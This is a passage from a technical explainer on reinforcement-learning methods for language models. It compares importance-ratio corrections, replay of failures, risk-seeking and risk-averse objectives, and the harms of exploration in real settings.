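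Rare choices again receive little weight. Yan and colleagues multiply each expert token by an importance ratio. They set the expert's probabilities to 1, since the true values are inconvenient to obtain, partly because the two models divide text into tokens differently. The ratio then equals the trained model's probability for the token, so training mostly reinforces expert tokens that the model already found likely. To counter this, they replace the ratio x with x/(x + 0.1). The table shows how strongly training then reinforces an expert token when the advantage is 1.

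| Model's probability for the expert's token | Ratio alone | With the replacement | Plain imitation, no ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.5 |

The replacement makes the pull on very rare tokens about ten times as strong but doesn't stop it from fading. LUFFY still scored 6.4 points higher on average than earlier outcome-based methods on six mathematics benchmarks. It also successfully trained Llama-3.1-8B on problems of varying difficulty, whereas on-policy training of that model succeeded only on simplified problems.

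Expert data can show a model a method it has never practised, but the LUFFY data would be poor evidence of how often a risky method succeeds, because Yan and colleagues discarded every expert solution that reached a wrong answer. A tool that works 20% of the time would appear to work every time in the solutions they kept, whereas true foregone payoffs include the losses. The resulting overestimate should at least shrink once the model uses the tool itself.

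### Old failures

Replaying the model's past attempts avoids this selection if the developer keeps the failures, but old failures need careful handling, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. In on-policy training, a failure makes similar attempts less likely, so they stop appearing and training stops lowering their probability. A stored failure is replayed on every pass through the data, however improbable it has become. Without a correction, training lowers its probability without limit and eventually damages the rest of the model. Replay also magnifies bad luck, since one unlucky failure replayed 100 times shifts the policy about as much as 100 separate failures.

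Forced tries carry a similar danger. If the tool is worse, an uncorrected forced failure pushes its log-odds down as hard when the model chooses it in 0.001% of attempts as when it chooses it in 10%. The log-odds therefore keep falling, and they would take a long time to recover if the tool later improved.

The importance ratio limits the damage from failures but also weakens the effect of successes. Suppose the model used the tool in 30% of attempts when the program stored them but uses it in only 0.1% now. The ratio is 0.0033, so an old success with the tool has almost no effect. Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, therefore gives every success a weight of 1 and every failure a weight equal to the ratio, up to a maximum of 1.

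With a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, TOPR would bring this tool back into use even if nine of its ten old attempts had failed. The average push toward using the tool is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.0033, or +0.097, per stored attempt. That overestimates the tool's worth, but it leads to new attempts, whose results can correct the estimate. On school mathematics with Llama 3 8B, performance under uncorrected updates dropped substantially as the data became more off-policy, and PPO stopped improving, while TOPR kept improving.

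Asymmetric REINFORCE, a method from Meta, lowers the baseline instead, which raises the advantage of every stored attempt equally, whatever its result. In a group with a mean reward of 0.375, lowering the baseline by 0.1 raises the advantage of a success from 0.625 to 0.725 and that of a failure from −0.375 to −0.275. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding a term that makes the model imitate the older policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that failures sampled from another policy aren't especially useful for learning.

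*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored higher on four of them, including MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%), but lower on three sets of competition problems. Imitating an older policy brings back a neglected option only if that policy used it. When a model trains on fresh attempts, a low baseline can even cause lock-in, as it did in experiments by Chung and colleagues.

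### Changing the objective

A model trained to maximize something other than the average payoff can judge a gamble correctly and still take it too often or too rarely by a risk-neutral standard. The table uses four objectives to compare a sure payoff of 0.6 with an attempt that pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Every row uses the true odds.

| What training maximises | Value of the attempt | Value of the sure payoff |
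|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Risk-seeking average, equation (13) with κ = 2 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Average of the better of two tries | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Average of the worst half of results | 0 | 0.60 |

Two of these objectives favour the attempt, although its average reward is lower. They could offset a model's tendency to avoid good gambles, but they would also make it accept bad ones. Showing the model the rewards of options it did not choose would not change either preference.

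Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, train with a risk-seeking version of GRPO. For each prompt, it maximises

(1/κ) · ln E[e^(κr)]  (13)

where r is the reward and E the average over the policy's attempts. As κ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average, and as κ grows, it approaches the highest possible reward. At κ = 2, an attempt that pays 1 only needs to succeed 36% of the time to beat a sure 0.6, compared with 60% under the ordinary average.

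When every reward is 0 or 1, as is common, equation (13) ranks the options on a prompt by success rate, just as the ordinary average does, but it weights prompts differently. With κ = 2, a small improvement counts about five times as much on a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time as on one that it solves 95% of the time. The method therefore shifts training toward hard prompts and does not make the model more or less risk-averse.

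Jiang and colleagues first tested it on a bandit problem with 100 options and fixed payoffs. The policy began concentrated on an option worth 0.6, while the best was worth 1. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, while runs with κ of 4 or more reached 1. Because the payoffs were fixed, ordinary training failed because of its starting policy, not unlucky payoffs. They also prove that raising κ beyond some point slows progress towards the best option.

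On six mathematics benchmarks, risk-seeking training helped most when a model could make many attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 42.0% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 37.5% with GRPO, while its single-attempt accuracy hardly changed (21.3%, against 21.4% with GRPO). Qwen3-4B improved over GRPO from 48.1% to 53.1% with 32 attempts and from 27.7% to 30.3% with one. But when allowed very many attempts, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B still did worse after risk-seeking training than before it. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from these models' starting policies.

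Takashiro and colleagues maximise the best reward among K attempts (max@K). This objective favours mixing different options as well as choosing options with variable payoffs. In the example above with K = 2, the best policy makes the uncertain attempt 80% of the time and takes the sure 0.6 otherwise. The better of two tries then averages 0.76, compared with 0.75 for always attempting, but a single try averages only 0.52, compared with 0.6 for always taking the sure option.

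PKPO, an earlier method for this objective, credits each answer with the amount by which it improves on the best of the others, which is never negative. Jiang and colleagues found that a policy trained this way quickly lost its variety, and blame the lack of negative advantages. Takashiro and colleagues subtract a baseline that makes the advantages in each group sum to zero. Compared with PKPO, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. With only a few attempts, ordinary GRPO remained competitive.

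Developers can also train for caution. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues do this using conditional value at risk, a measure that counts only the worst share α of results. They start with full batches and gradually narrow them to the attempts with the lowest rewards, because a model that saw only those attempts would never learn what a good result looks like.

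The main task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, GPT-2 scored −0.44 with this method and −1.16 with ordinary reinforcement learning (higher is more positive). The standard deviations over three runs were 0.51 and 0.37, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The text also became slightly less fluent by one standard measure. Because the method selects the lowest rewards across the whole batch, it partly selects difficult prompts, and some of the gain may come from extra training on them.

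In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model whose user can set α. They trained it at five levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at levels in between. On a safety benchmark, its worst 20% of responses scored 8.54 on average, compared with 8.58 for a model trained specifically for that level and 5.57 for one trained for the worst 90%. An untrained model given instructions in the prompt scored only 0.98. The main experiments used a 70-million-parameter model, and automatic scorers rated the responses.

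A model trained in this way may refuse a gamble that is better on average than the safe option. Suppose the safe option pays a sure 1, while the gamble pays 1.43 nine times in ten and loses 1.9 otherwise. The gamble averages 1.1, but the worst half of its results averages only 0.77. With α = 0.5, the developer has asked the model to prefer the sure 1, but an evaluator who knew nothing about the training could mistake this preference for the hot stove effect.

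### When a bad result does real harm

Failed attempts during exploration matter little when they only waste computing time, but much more when they harm people or property. Suppose a refactoring tool sometimes corrupts a code repository. To be 95% confident that this happens less than once in 1,000 uses, a developer needs about 3,000 uses without any corruption. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, the tool will corrupt about three repositories on average over that many uses.

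Forced tries and high sampling temperatures do no lasting damage in a training sandbox, because the program restores the files afterwards. An agent that learns from its users' real projects doesn't have this protection. It can learn from logged attempts without causing new damage, but the logs contain few results for options that people and earlier models also avoided.

Broader exploration can also cause harm even when it works as intended. In molecule design, a search that finds more high-reward molecules may also find more dangerous ones, so Sinha and colleagues recommend pairing their method with toxicity filters. A method that preserves variety will also preserve harmful options if they score well, so the reward or a separate filter has to exclude them.

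Some tasks have no adequate sandbox. Liu and colleagues name medical advice, legal assistance and disaster management as fields where even a small chance of severe harm may be unacceptable. A developer in these fields may decide not to try an option, knowing that the model might be underestimating it, because testing it would put people at risk.
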